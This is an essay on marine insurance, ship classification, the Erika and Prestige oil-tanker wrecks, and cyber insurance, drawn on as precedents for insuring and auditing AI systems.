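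Suppose a £20 inspection would have reduced the chance of losing that ship by one percentage point. It would have saved the 45 underwriters £55 between them on average, so it was worth doing. But an underwriter who paid for it alone would have saved at most £1.50. The register had solved this problem for hulls by letting every subscriber use the same survey, but not for loading, which changed with every voyage.

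Underwriters also had no time to investigate. They had to accept or decline a risk on the spot, so all they could do was look up the ship's class. One underwriter, whose book Plimsoll reproduced, took on an average of 23 risks a day.

Underwriters also had little reason to contest a claim afterwards. An underwriter who won would save at most £150, while the owner had the whole £5,500 at stake. James Hall, a Newcastle shipowner and insurance company director, described a case in which the company proved that a ship had been unseaworthy but spent about three times the sum in dispute on legal costs. The evidence had usually sunk with the ship. Surviving crew soon left on other ships, and many feared that no owner would hire them again if they testified.

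An underwriter who refused to pay also looked dishonest, because he had taken the premium without complaint. Brokers wanted claims settled quickly and took their business to underwriters who settled them. Plimsoll thought disputing a claim would end an underwriter's career, and that underwriters did so in fewer than one in 50,000 cases, though he gave no source for that figure.

In fire insurance, by contrast, a single company usually insured a whole factory, employed its own solicitors and had enough at stake to use them. This fits Trout's finding that insurers do more to prevent losses when they have a large sum at risk on one policy. Dividing the risk on a ship among 45 people protected each of them from ruin but removed most of their reason to inspect the ship.

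Underwriters did avoid owners they distrusted. An owner with a bad name paid more for insurance in his home port, then had to look for it in London, and eventually could not get it there either. Plimsoll had seen slips on which brokers promised that the cargo would not travel in ships belonging to certain named owners. Avoiding bad owners worked slowly, and only after ships had sunk. It could also move the loss to someone else. One underwriter learned by letter that a ship he had insured was leaving India badly overloaded. He reinsured his share at Lloyd's, and when the ship sank, the other underwriters paid.

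### Overloading and over-insurance

Plimsoll used the example of a ship that could safely carry 900 tons to explain why owners were tempted to overload. The freight on the first 700 tons covered the costs of the voyage, and the freight on the other 200 was profit. Loading another 200 tons doubled the profit while adding less than a quarter to the cargo.

Insurance can make overloading profitable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that freight is £1 a ton, the ship is worth £10,000, and loading an extra 200 tons raises the chance of sinking from 1% to 4%. The owner gains £200 in freight. An uninsured owner also bears an extra expected loss of £300 on the ship, and so has no reason to overload it. An owner insured for the full value bears none of that loss and keeps the £200. The premium does not change, because the underwriter never sees how deep the ship is floating.

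Plimsoll wanted the law to limit insurance to two-thirds of a ship's value, as he said Dutch law did. In this example, the owner would then bear £100 of the extra expected loss, still less than the £200 gain. The limit would have discouraged some overloading, but only a lower limit would have prevented this case.

It would have been more effective against owners who insured a ship for more than it was worth. In one case that Plimsoll cited, two owners bought a ship for £7,500, declared that it was worth £13,000 and insured it for £10,000. It sank with everyone on board, and the owners made £2,500.

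Plimsoll also described a ship that left for the Baltic in November with a cargo of railway iron. Under the society's guideline for that type of ship, the main deck should have been more than two feet above the water, but it was nearly three feet below it. The ship sank about eighteen miles from the English coast, and a fishing boat rescued the crew. The underwriters paid, and the owner told Plimsoll that the payment was proof that nothing had been wrong.

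### The mutual clubs

Owners who could not find an underwriter formed clubs, called mutuals, to insure one another. At the end of each year, the members paid a "call" to cover that year's losses. The clubs insured their members' ships, unlike today's protection and indemnity clubs, which insure shipowners' liabilities to others. Since every member paid for every wreck, each had a reason to make sure the others' ships were sound. Trout finds that mutuals have the best record of preventing losses.

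Plimsoll listed seven of these clubs that had failed between 1864 and 1870, most of them after very large calls on their members. One club called for 18% of the insured value in one year and 30% in the next, which suggests that its members were losing about a quarter of their insured fleet a year. An owner with a good ship could insure it much more cheaply elsewhere, so the clubs were left with the ships that nobody else wanted, an extreme form of adverse selection. Shared losses gave the members a motive to police one another, but a club made up of rejected ships could not turn the worst away without losing most of its business.

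Inspection seems to have worked better where one customer hired a whole fleet. Antony Gibbs and Sons, a London firm, shipped guano from Peru in 300 to 400 vessels a year. After many of them sank, the firm began to survey each one before and after loading, and no ship could clear customs without the surveyor's certificate. A former surveyor told Plimsoll that none had foundered in the next four years.

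### The Royal Commission

The government appointed a royal commission on unseaworthy ships in March 1873, and Hansard records that its remit included the system of marine insurance. Its preliminary report supported parts of Plimsoll's account. According to a summary from The Times, reprinted in Lifeboat magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission*, witnesses confidently asserted that owners were sending many hundreds of unsound wooden ships to sea. The society's surveyors knew these ships, but nobody had a list of them because their owners had withdrawn them from the register.

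The commissioners doubted much of the rest. Plimsoll had said the Board of Trade held only three inquiries into wrecks in 1869, but the commissioners found records of 37. They mentioned "many other inaccuracies" but gave Plimsoll credit for drawing attention to the deaths. They thought the story of the guano ships depended too much on one man's memory, and were more impressed by the surveyor who inspected ships for the Indian government. Over twenty years, with about two hundred sailings a year, well-built ships with limits on their loading had reached India in almost perfect safety. This is not a clean test, because a government that hires two hundred ships a year can choose good ones.

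Plimsoll's main statistic is also open to some doubt. He wrote that neglected repairs and overloading caused more than half of all losses, and relied on a Board of Trade report for 1868. The report does say that unseaworthy, overloaded or badly equipped ships "of the collier class" made up about half of the trading vessels wrecked or damaged. But its table appears to count every ship in the coal, ore and stone trades toward that half, sound or not. The same report attributes only 1,013, or 8%, of the 12,625 wrecks and accidents other than collisions in the ten years to 1868 to defects in the ship or its equipment. That figure is probably too low, since a rotten ship that sank in a gale would often have been recorded as lost to the weather. The true share may lie between 8% and half.

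The commissioners thought that any limit on insurance tied to a ship's value would be impracticable, but found that insurers had more means of acting together than Plimsoll acknowledged. Salvage associations in London and Liverpool, which worked for underwriters, collected reports of overloading from their agents. In dangerous cases the secretary wrote to the owner, usually with success. Plimsoll had argued that no organisation could help, because the proof of wrongdoing sank with the ship. This was a good objection to contesting claims, but the associations' letters did not depend on such proof because they were sent before the ship sailed.

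The commissioners also considered making classification compulsory. They thought it would probably stop many unseaworthy ships, but they saw many objections to giving the committee of Lloyd's Register control over the whole merchant fleet. A strict survey would have to check how the cargo was stowed at every departure, including those from foreign ports. Owners might move their ships to foreign flags. The report also described earlier safety laws, including one on testing chain cables, as ineffective and even harmful.

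The history of chain cables is more encouraging. Lloyd's Register made testing them a condition of class in the early 1860s, and in 1864 Parliament adopted its specifications for all ships. But the law did little good until the government also controlled who did the testing. Less scrupulous testing firms appeared after 1864, and in 1871 the law changed again. The Board of Trade then asked Lloyd's Register to do the testing, as the only body it trusted to be impartial.

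The Spectator's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* complained that the preliminary report mostly listed difficulties. The final report, in July 1874, was more definite. The Spectator reported that the commissioners thought the government already had enough power to stop unseaworthy ships, and wanted owners to face more liability instead. An owner who sent out an unseaworthy ship would owe unlimited damages for the resulting deaths and losses, including to the families of drowned sailors, unless he could prove he had taken all reasonable care. Owners would not be able to exclude this liability by contract.

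The proposal addressed a gap left by both classification and marine insurance. As in the timber trade, underwriters paid nothing for a crew's deaths. The proposal would have made those deaths cost the owner money, and would have required the owner, rather than the victims, to produce the evidence. According to Hansard, the government replied that it could not legislate on the report in that session.

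### The load line

Parliament eventually chose a simpler remedy, a mark on the ship's side showing how deeply it could be loaded. Underwriters and surveyors already used a rough guide called Lloyd's Rule, which required three inches of freeboard (the height of the deck above the water) for every foot of depth in the hold. A ship with a hold eighteen feet deep needed four and a half feet of freeboard.

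The society's surveyors told the Royal Commission that rules on freeboard were necessary to save lives. Most other witnesses opposed a fixed line. Some argued that a rule based on depth alone would encourage builders to make ships lighter and weaker. Owners of small coasting vessels said it would send them to the workhouse. The commissioners declined to recommend a line based on the depth of the hold.

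Plimsoll answered the technical objection by arguing that the line did not have to be exact. Experts disagreed about the right freeboard, so he would have let each owner choose whichever recognised scale allowed the deepest loading. He wanted to stop only ships that were overloaded on every scale. The line also suited the problem better than a hull survey, which soon went out of date and could not show how much cargo the ship would carry next week. Anyone on the quay could see whether a painted mark was under water.

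Lloyd's Register acted on freeboard before Parliament did. The Oxford study describes freeboard as compulsory for the Register's classed ships from 1874. History Hit's *The Plimsoll Line* describes a narrower rule, under which new ships with a light "awning" deck above the main one had to carry a painted load line to get a class. Either way, the Register could not enforce the rule on unclassed ships, because their owners had no class to lose.

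A bill of Plimsoll's narrowly failed in the Commons, and a temporary Merchant Shipping Act followed in August 1875, according to Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line*. In 1876 Parliament made load lines compulsory but let owners decide where to put them, so an owner who wanted to overload a ship could paint the line higher. The law did not fix the line's position until an Act of 1890, which was based on Lloyd's Rule and made Lloyd's Register one of three bodies that could survey ships for freeboard.

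Insurance law changed less. Hansard records that Thomas Brassey, one of the royal commissioners, asked the Commons in 1875 for an inquiry into limiting marine insurance to owners' actual losses. A later royal commission, on loss of life at sea, proposed that owners should bear 3% of the value they put on their ships, according to Papers Past's *Loss of life at Sea*. In the overloaded ship example, that would have cost the owner £9 in expected losses, against a gain of £200.

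By 1888 Lloyd's Register classed 58% of the world's shipping capacity, and many governments exempted the ships it classed from their own inspections, relying instead on certificates that had begun as information for underwriters.

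## Modern ship classification and the wrecks of the Erika and the Prestige

A shipowner today must have a ship classed for almost any commercial use, because hull insurers, banks, and the oil companies and others that charter ships usually require it. The owner chooses the classification society, pays its fees and can switch to another.

The owner also chooses the flag, meaning the country that registers the ship. Treaties require the flag state to certify that the ship meets international rules on safety equipment, loading and pollution. Many flag states have few surveyors, so they delegate the work to the societies that already class the ships. The same society then inspects a ship for both its owner and the flag state, and the owner pays for both inspections. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, a set of United Nations trade statistics, counts about 116,000 merchant ships at the start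 of 2026. Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners had the largest fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers.

About twelve large societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), and together they class over 90% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to IACS (2025). The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) reports in its *Annual Review 2025* that it classed 312 million gross tons at the end of 2025, the largest fleet of any society. IACS members compete for shipowners' business but share some minimum rules, including a procedure for ships that move from one society to another.

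Unlike the underwriters who ran the register of 1760, a modern classification society loses nothing directly when a ship it has approved sinks, unless a court orders it to pay. It still has to protect its reputation, because shipowners would not pay for a classification that insurers had stopped trusting. But it earns the fee for a lenient survey immediately, while its reputation suffers only if the ship later fails and somebody traces the failure to the survey. Auditors paid by AI developers would have the same conflict of interest.

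### The liability clubs

The insurers with most to lose from a bad ship are now the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutuals that cover shipowners' liabilities to others, such as injured crew, owners of damaged cargo and victims of oil spills. They grew out of a gap in the hull policy, which traditionally paid only three-quarters of the damage an owner caused to another ship in a collision. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, adds that an Act of 1854 exposed British owners to new claims for deaths and injuries, which ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. Owners founded the first club in 1855.

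Twelve clubs now form the International Group. American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations* puts their share of ocean-going tonnage at about 90%, while Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* puts it at 85%. The clubs compete for members but share large claims. Under the 2026/27 arrangement, they divide a single claim as follows (UK P&I Club, 2025).

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
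|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together, through a pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers, with the clubs' captive, Hydra, keeping part of the lowest layer |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance policy |

Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion, according to International Group of P&I Clubs' *Sustainability Report*.

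Sharing claims could weaken a club's reasons to turn away careless owners, since the other clubs would pay for most of a disaster. Each club still has some reason to avoid them, because it pays the first $10 million of a claim itself and the pool's formula charges less to clubs with good records. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) attributes the club's low share of the pool, 7.63%, to its recent record. Clubs can also inspect ships, raise a member's contribution or refuse to renew. Afroze credits clubs with substantial improvements in safety but does not measure the effect.

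Reinsurers are more cautious about correlated losses. They cover each claim from a malicious cyber attack or a pandemic in full up to $750 million. Above that, they pay at most $1.6 billion a year in total for each of the two causes, and the clubs must share any shortfall. Reinsurers also exclude war risks in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian waters from the main war liability programme, and the clubs have bought a separate $125 million of cover for those risks.

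Afroze proposes compulsory mutual pools for AI, based on the shipping clubs, with one for each industry. A pool might pay claims up to $50 million itself, share those up to $500 million with the other pools and reinsure the rest. Compulsory membership would deal with the adverse selection that ruined several of the clubs Plimsoll described. But the shipping clubs insure about 65,000 vessels, which rarely sink together, while many companies in an AI pool might use the same AI model and so could make claims at the same time.

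### The Erika

The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The French commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM) reconstructed the ship's history in its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*.

The ship was built in Japan in 1975 and had since sailed under eight names and three flags. Four IACS members had classed it in turn. Its owner was a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian companies, and the commission could not establish with certainty who owned the Liberian companies. The ship carried mostly heavy fuel oil, and that trade used old ships and paid too little to cover proper maintenance.

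Its worst corrosion was in the ballast tanks, which held seawater when the ship sailed without cargo. The two No. 2 tanks, one on each side, had once carried oil, which protects steel. After their conversion to ballast tanks, they had almost no protective coating left. Bureau Veritas, the French society that classed the ship until 1998, found these tanks unacceptable in April 1997 and required new steel for the worst parts.

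In February 1998 a surveyor from the Italian society RINA examined the ship before a possible transfer. He found that some deck plates had lost between 18% and 68% of their thickness, and that frames in the No. 2 tanks had cracked. Corroded access ladders made the tanks difficult to inspect, and he could not inspect the starboard one, which later failed. He reported that RINA should not accept the ship without major repairs.

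RINA did accept it that summer, after a five-yearly survey and repairs in Montenegro. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which the commission thought too few for a ship of that size. The upper frames of the No. 2 tanks had lost up to 27% of their thickness. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, but RINA's surveyor was not there for all of the work. RINA recorded in its report that some of the new deck plates were 12 mm thick, where the originals had been 16 mm. It then gave the ship its highest class.

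On 24 November 1999, RINA finished an annual survey of the Erika in Sicily. Its surveyor saw that the deck supports in the No. 2 tanks had thinned but did not measure them. He asked for measurements and any necessary repairs by the end of January. RINA let the ship keep its class until then, but it sank eighteen days after the survey.

RINA had been stricter with the company that managed the ship. In August it found serious failings in the company's safety procedures and recommended that Malta, the flag state, suspend the company's safety certificate. The commission thought a suspension might have changed what happened, so delegation failed here because Malta did not act on its inspector's recommendation.

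### How the hull failed

The commission's engineers calculated the forces on the hull to find out why it broke. A loaded ship bends like a beam, and IACS rules set the largest bending load it may carry in calm water. When the Erika entered the Bay of Biscay, its bending load was 74% of that maximum. Corrosion had weakened the hull, but the worst section the engineers checked was still 3.4% stronger than the rules required.

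The failure began with a crack in the wall between a cargo tank and the No. 2 starboard ballast tank. Oil ran through the crack, making the ship lean. The wall had supported the frames inside the ballast tank, and once it cracked, they began to buckle. The side of the ship then cracked, and early the next morning a large piece of it fell off. With both tanks open to the sea, the load on the hull rose to about 165% of the permitted maximum, and the hull broke about two hours after the piece fell off.

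The rules therefore relied on the wrong measurement for this ship. The average thickness of the steel was acceptable over most of the hull, but the dangerous corrosion was in deep pits a few square centimetres across. The commission's calculations assumed that every joint was intact, although the wreck showed that some welds had disappeared.

The commission considered insufficient maintenance and corrosion the decisive causes, with the repairs in Montenegro contributing. RINA's own investigation emphasised that people had misjudged and mishandled the first crack, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. The commission agreed that the master should have told the French authorities sooner, but concluded that nothing could have saved the ship in its last hours. ITIC's *Erika* reports that experts appointed by the French courts also blamed the corroded ballast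 tanks, and Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika* reports that Malta's inquiry found corrosion a significant factor. RINA had the most to gain from blaming the crew, so the agreement among the others carries more weight.

The societies could also have learned from one another. The Erika was one of eight ships built to the same design, each about 1,000 tonnes lighter than comparable tankers. Most of them developed structural problems, including buckled decks and broken supports. IACS members classed all eight but did not share what they knew. They treated their files as confidential to the owner, whereas the register of 1760 had served every subscriber.

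### The Prestige

The Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas and classed by ABS, was carrying 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil past north-west Spain when a large wave struck it on 13 November 2002. Its empty No. 3 starboard wing tank gave way. The ship broke up and sank six days later.

ABS found corrosion in the Prestige's No. 3 wing tanks on both sides during a five-yearly survey in Guangzhou in 2001. The yard replaced 363 tons of steel, much of it in those tanks, according to Professional Mariner. ABS surveyed the ship again in Dubai in May 2002, and The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster* describes it as fully in class, with no repairs outstanding.

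The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) concluded that the wave had probably exposed an existing weakness in the tank. It suggested that this weakness probably came from some combination of corrosion, metal fatigue, damage from other ships during oil transfers in St Petersburg, and stresses where the yard had joined new steel to old. When the Prestige left Latvia, its cargo put only 56% of the permitted bending load on the hull. Like the Erika, it was within the limits for the whole hull but failed at one weak place.

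Both inquiries raised the possibility that repairs required to keep the ship in class had weakened it. Replacing a corroded plate restores the thickness a surveyor measures, but can concentrate stress in the old steel beside it. The French commission recommended scrapping ships once repairs became so extensive that they might do more harm than good, but a classification society would lose a customer each time it followed this advice.

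The evidence against ABS is weaker than the evidence against RINA. The Bahamas could not say which weakness caused the first failure, and the broken tank lay on the seabed. MarineLink reported that ABS asked IACS to audit its surveys, with observers from the European Union, the Bahamas and other outside bodies. But the Bahamas was hardly a neutral judge of the surveys, since ABS had carried them out on its behalf. After the wreck, BahamasB2B quoted the country's transport minister as being satisfied with them.

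Spain's decisions also affected the size of the spill. The master and later the salvage team asked to bring the ship to a sheltered place, where they might have transferred the oil. The authorities instead ordered it out to sea, where the damage to the ship grew worse.

### Whether records predict wrecks

Under port state control, countries can inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and detain substandard ones. These inspections give insurers evidence that comes from neither the owner nor the classification society. The Prestige had passed five such inspections since 1998, with four minor deficiencies and no detentions.

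The Erika had a worse record. Inspectors detained it in 1996 and 1997, and in May 1998 inspectors in Norway found eleven deficiencies, including hull corrosion. Its inspection-priority score would then have been 40. A year later, inspectors in Sardinia recorded an extended inspection but checked only the certificates. They found nothing wrong, which cancelled the priority Norway had requested. By the time of the wreck, the Erika's score was 12, while a bulk carrier that got into difficulty off the Loire the same night, and survived, had a score of 22.

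None of these inspectors examined the Erika's ballast tanks, the part that failed, and neither did the oil companies that inspected the ship seven times in its last year. They came while the ship was in port handling cargo, when entering a tank was difficult, so they relied on certificates and what the master said, and their many inspections produced very little independent information about the tanks.

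Larger samples suggest that inspection records have some value. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses (2007) combined records of more than 180,000 port inspections and some 11,700 casualties between 1999 and 2004. They estimated that an inspection could reduce a ship's chance of a very serious casualty by about 5%. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2009) studied about 26,500 inspections in Indian Ocean ports. The ship's age accounted for about 40% of the explained differences in detention, and the society that had certified it for the flag state accounted for 31%.

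The second result shows that some societies' ships did worse, but it doesn't show that the societies' surveys were the cause. Owners of bad ships may look for lenient societies, and inspectors who know a society's reputation may search its ships harder. An insurer can still use the correlation to set premiums. A government deciding whether stricter surveys would prevent wrecks needs to know the cause, and would learn more by comparing similar ships before and after a society tightened its rules.

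Ratings of flag states have the same weakness. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) lists Malta and the Bahamas among the registers with at most one poor result on nineteen indicators. The indicators include port inspection results and the treaties a country has ratified, which are weak evidence of the condition inside a particular ballast tank. Both registers may also have improved since the wrecks.

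ABS defended its record with a different statistic. MarineLink quoted ABS's president as saying that structural failure at sea had sunk only one ABS-classed tanker in the 25 years before the Prestige. This suggests that such losses were rare, but a comparison with other societies would also require the number and ages of the tankers each had classed.

### Whether classifiers pay for mistakes

Courts could give societies the financial stake that underwriters once had, but in the leading English case they declined to. In 1986 the Nicholas H, a cargo ship, developed cracks on a voyage from South America and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society NKK called for permanent repairs, but when the owners objected, he agreed to let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later with all its cargo.

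The cargo was worth about $6 million, but maritime law let the shipowner limit its liability, and the shipowner settled for $500,000. The cargo owners sued NKK for the rest. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected the claim by four votes to one. The majority accepted for the purpose of argument that the surveyor had been careless, but thought it unfair to make the society liable. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who each had their own insurance. If societies could be held liable, they would need insurance too, and would pass the cost on to shipowners. The judges also feared that societies would become defensive and refuse to survey the ships that most needed surveying.

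Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought that a surveyor who let a damaged ship sail should owe a duty to the owners of its cargo. The majority also overlooked deterrence in its argument about cost. If NKK had faced even a 10% chance of paying the remaining $5.5 million, its surveyor's decision would have had an expected cost of $550,000, probably more than any fee the society stood to lose.

French courts took the opposite view of RINA's conduct over the Erika. In 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total, the ship's owner and its manager. It fined RINA €375,000 and ordered the four to pay €192 million in damages between them. An appeal court raised the damages to about €200 million in 2010, and France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction in 2012. The courts rejected RINA's argument that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts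 because it had certified the ship for Malta. Total had paid most of the victims before the 2012 judgment, so the judgment does not show how much of the loss fell on RINA.

Spain sued ABS in New York over the Prestige, seeking about $1 billion. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled for ABS. The court assumed, without deciding, that a classification society might owe a coastal country a duty not to act recklessly, which carelessness alone would not breach, but it found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. Spain had more success at home against the ship's P&I club, which the Spanish Supreme Court held liable in 2016 for up to $1 billion, the policy limit. The club fought enforcement in the English courts, relying on a rule that it reimburses a member only after the member has paid the claim, which an owner without the assets to pay cannot do.

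RINA faces a further case over the Al Salam Boccaccio 98, a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing about 1,000 people. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that RINA could claim immunity for certifying the ship on Panama's behalf only if it had exercised public powers. According to *Negligenze del Rina. La perizia inguaia la multinazionale* (2026), three experts found that water pumped in to correct the ship's list had escaped into the garage and made the ship unstable. They thought more effective certification by RINA would probably have led to better management of the ship. If the court hearing the case agrees, RINA could have to pay the victims' full damages, even if other parties share the blame.

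### The European Union's rules

The European Union has regulated classification societies since 1994 and tightened its rules after the Erika sank. Under the current Regulation 391/2009, a society needs recognition from the European Commission before an EU country can delegate ship inspections to it. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control the society, and it may not depend on a single company for much of its revenue. The Commission assesses each society at least every two years, and inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency visit its offices. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, and can also withdraw its recognition.

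The regulation also makes it harder for owners to escape an unwelcome survey by changing classification societies. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, as the French commission had recommended. The new society may not issue certificates until the owner has completed overdue surveys and repairs. RINA's surveyor had already found the corrosion on the Erika, so a more complete history would have helped less than a closer check of the repairs.

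Directive 2009/15 covers the contracts between governments and classification societies. If a court orders a government to pay for an accident caused by a society's gross negligence, the government can recover the money from the society. For ordinary negligence, a government may agree to cap the amount it can recover, at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. The €2 million minimum is 1% of the damages in the Erika case. The directive gives victims no new right to sue the society themselves.

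Shipowners still choose and pay the society that surveys their ships, but a society that lost EU recognition would lose many of its customers, so the threat of withdrawal is serious. The EU withdrew recognition from the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, so that case doesn't show how it would treat a large society whose surveys were poor. Large oil spills later became less common, but it is difficult to credit this to better supervision because governments also phased out single-hull tankers like the Erika and the Prestige.

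### Leaving for weaker insurers and classifiers

An owner will accept strict surveys only if a respected class is worth more than it costs. Suppose an old tanker needs $5 million of new steel to stay with a strict society, while a lenient one would pass it as it is. Staying would earn the owner an extra $2 million a year. The repairs pay for themselves if the ship has three years left, but not if it has two. The oldest ships, which often need the most work, are therefore the most likely to move to a lenient society.

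Sanctions have made leaving more profitable. From December 2022, the G7 countries let their insurers cover shipments of Russian crude oil only if the oil sold below a set price. Owners who wanted to carry oil sold above that price needed other insurance, and many bought old tankers to do it. These ships are often called the dark fleet because some switch off their tracking signals to hide their movements. The *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026) by the German insurance broker Georg Duncker describes a growing number of ageing ships outside the International Group and warns of uninsured pollution.

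IACS also expelled the Russian register in 2022, which protected the association's standing but left it with no influence over the register's ships. The clubs have a similar difficulty, because when the worst ships leave, the clubs' claims may fall while the risk to coastal countries rises. Some replacement insurance was worthless. Norway's financial regulator found that Ro Marine had been issuing insurance certificates without a licence, and some ships in the dark fleet carried them.

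Ships can also evade the rules without leaving their insurers. More than 150 fishing vessels in the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans have had long gaps in their tracking signals. Many of these vessels are from France and Spain, and many are insured in Britain. The signals help prevent collisions, and the law usually allows a master to switch them off only in immediate danger. Some owners blamed piracy for the gaps, although their vessels were far from any pirates.

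P&I clubs could require working trackers and enforce this at each renewal. Their rules already require members to obey the flag state's safety laws, and a club could probably refuse to pay for a collision while the tracker was illegally off. Yet clubs have continued to renew the cover. A club that expects to reject the claim can keep the contributions without doing anything to prevent the collision, and the crew of the other boat may then have only the vessel's owner to sue.

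## Cyber insurance and losses that strike together

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, stolen data and computer failures. It is the closest precedent for insuring AI, because cyber insurers also have to assess complicated, fast-changing software that many of their customers share. A typical policy covers the company's own losses, such as lost sales and the cost of restoring data, as well as its liability to customers and others. It usually also pays for lawyers and investigators after an attack.

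Insurers began selling cyber insurance in the 1990s. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report published by an association of insurance companies, found that worldwide premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025. The 2025 total is still only about 1% of all property and liability insurance premiums, and roughly one in ten small and medium-sized businesses has a policy. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow in much the same way. They value the American cyber market at $16.6 billion, but that figure is probably worldwide, since Pain and Romanosky put North America's share at about two-thirds of the world total, or under $11 billion.

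### Why insurers did little to improve security

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. People who received these notices began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. By 2012 the American government hoped this insurance would also make computers more secure, and that October the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to enlarge the market. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. They could also change their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could change its rules.

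Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers never managed this. The first reason they give is a lack of data. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, and they kept quiet about those to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also listed missing data among the market's core problems. Even good records would have gone out of date, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences.

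Insurers' claims files were less useful than the government had hoped. The lawyers insurers hired to manage an investigation sometimes did not want anyone to write down which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the document. Negligence rules encourage this kind of concealment, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it left insurers unable to tell which precautions had failed.

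Insurers also found it hard to judge a company's security before selling it a policy. A large company's network contains thousands of machines and programs, and testing them properly takes specialists and time. Most insurers sent a long questionnaire instead. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password) even if some old accounts didn't have it turned on. A ship surveyor who relied on the owner's answers would likewise have missed the corrosion in the Erika's ballast tanks.

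Since insurers could not measure a company's security, most based its premium on its revenue and industry. Revenue and industry predict claims well enough across thousands of customers to keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spent money on better security got little or no discount. An insurer that examined customers more closely risked losing business, because brokers and customers pressed for quick, unintrusive assessments and a rival was usually willing to offer one.

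Records from one of the largest American insurance brokers support much of this account. In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen describes a study of policies sold between 2019 and 2022 that compared companies that planned to apply for cover with those that obtained it. Companies' answers to a questionnaire about their own security helped predict who got a policy. Scores from outside firms that scan companies' systems have some value in predicting attacks, but they did not help predict who got a policy and had no meaningful effect on premiums, possibly because only the larger insurers usually had access to them. Insurers mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

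Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to recur with AI, and some to be worse. Companies rarely have to report harm from AI, and an insurer may not be able to tell whether AI played a part in a loss. Testing a model takes skills that few insurers have. Experts also agree less about which precautions work, beyond general ideas such as audits and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for frequent accidents that are hard to hide, such as self-driving car crashes, which insurers may learn to price well.

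Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require AI companies to report harm and test their systems, rather than wait for insurers to do it. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. They accept that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, so their case for compulsory reporting is stronger than their case for detailed safety rules. Better reporting would also help insurers.

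### Required precautions and crude prices

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to solve these problems. They now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches computers for signs of an attack). Some also scan their customers' systems throughout the year, so they rely less on an annual questionnaire.

The best evidence for this is that insurers turn customers away. Allianz refused to cover an airport that let staff log in remotely without multi-factor authentication and had weak backups and poor control over its suppliers. Such requirements can improve security even if the premium does not depend on them, because a company must meet them to get any cover. The need to have a ship classed has the same effect on shipowners.

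It is harder to say how many attacks the requirement has prevented. According to Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*, companies using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to have a cyber incident than those using weaker forms. That comparison leaves out companies with no multi-factor authentication, so it does not measure the benefit of the basic requirement. Criminals have also developed tools that get around the weaker forms.

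Security specialists had recommended multi-factor authentication long before insurers required it, so insurers helped more by enforcing the precaution than by discovering it. The example therefore applies only partly to AI, where specialists do not yet agree on an equivalent precaution. Trout suggests that insurers could learn more by running their own test attacks on AI systems, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to its limits.

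A scan from outside can find an exposed login page or an out-of-date program, but it cannot show how a company has set up its internal systems or whether its backups work. Some insurers now get better information through their customers' cloud providers. Google Cloud customers, for example, can send live reports on their security settings to Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. These reports come closer to an inspection than a questionnaire does, but they cover only the systems that Google hosts.

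Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that it still discourages excessive activity. Suppose an insurer charges software companies $2,000 for every $1 million of revenue, which matches the industry's average claims. A company planning a new service with $10 million of annual revenue would pay another $20,000 a year, and would drop the service if that exceeded the service's expected profit. But if the company could halve the expected claims by spending $5,000 on testing, the added premium would still be $20,000, so the testing would not save it any money.

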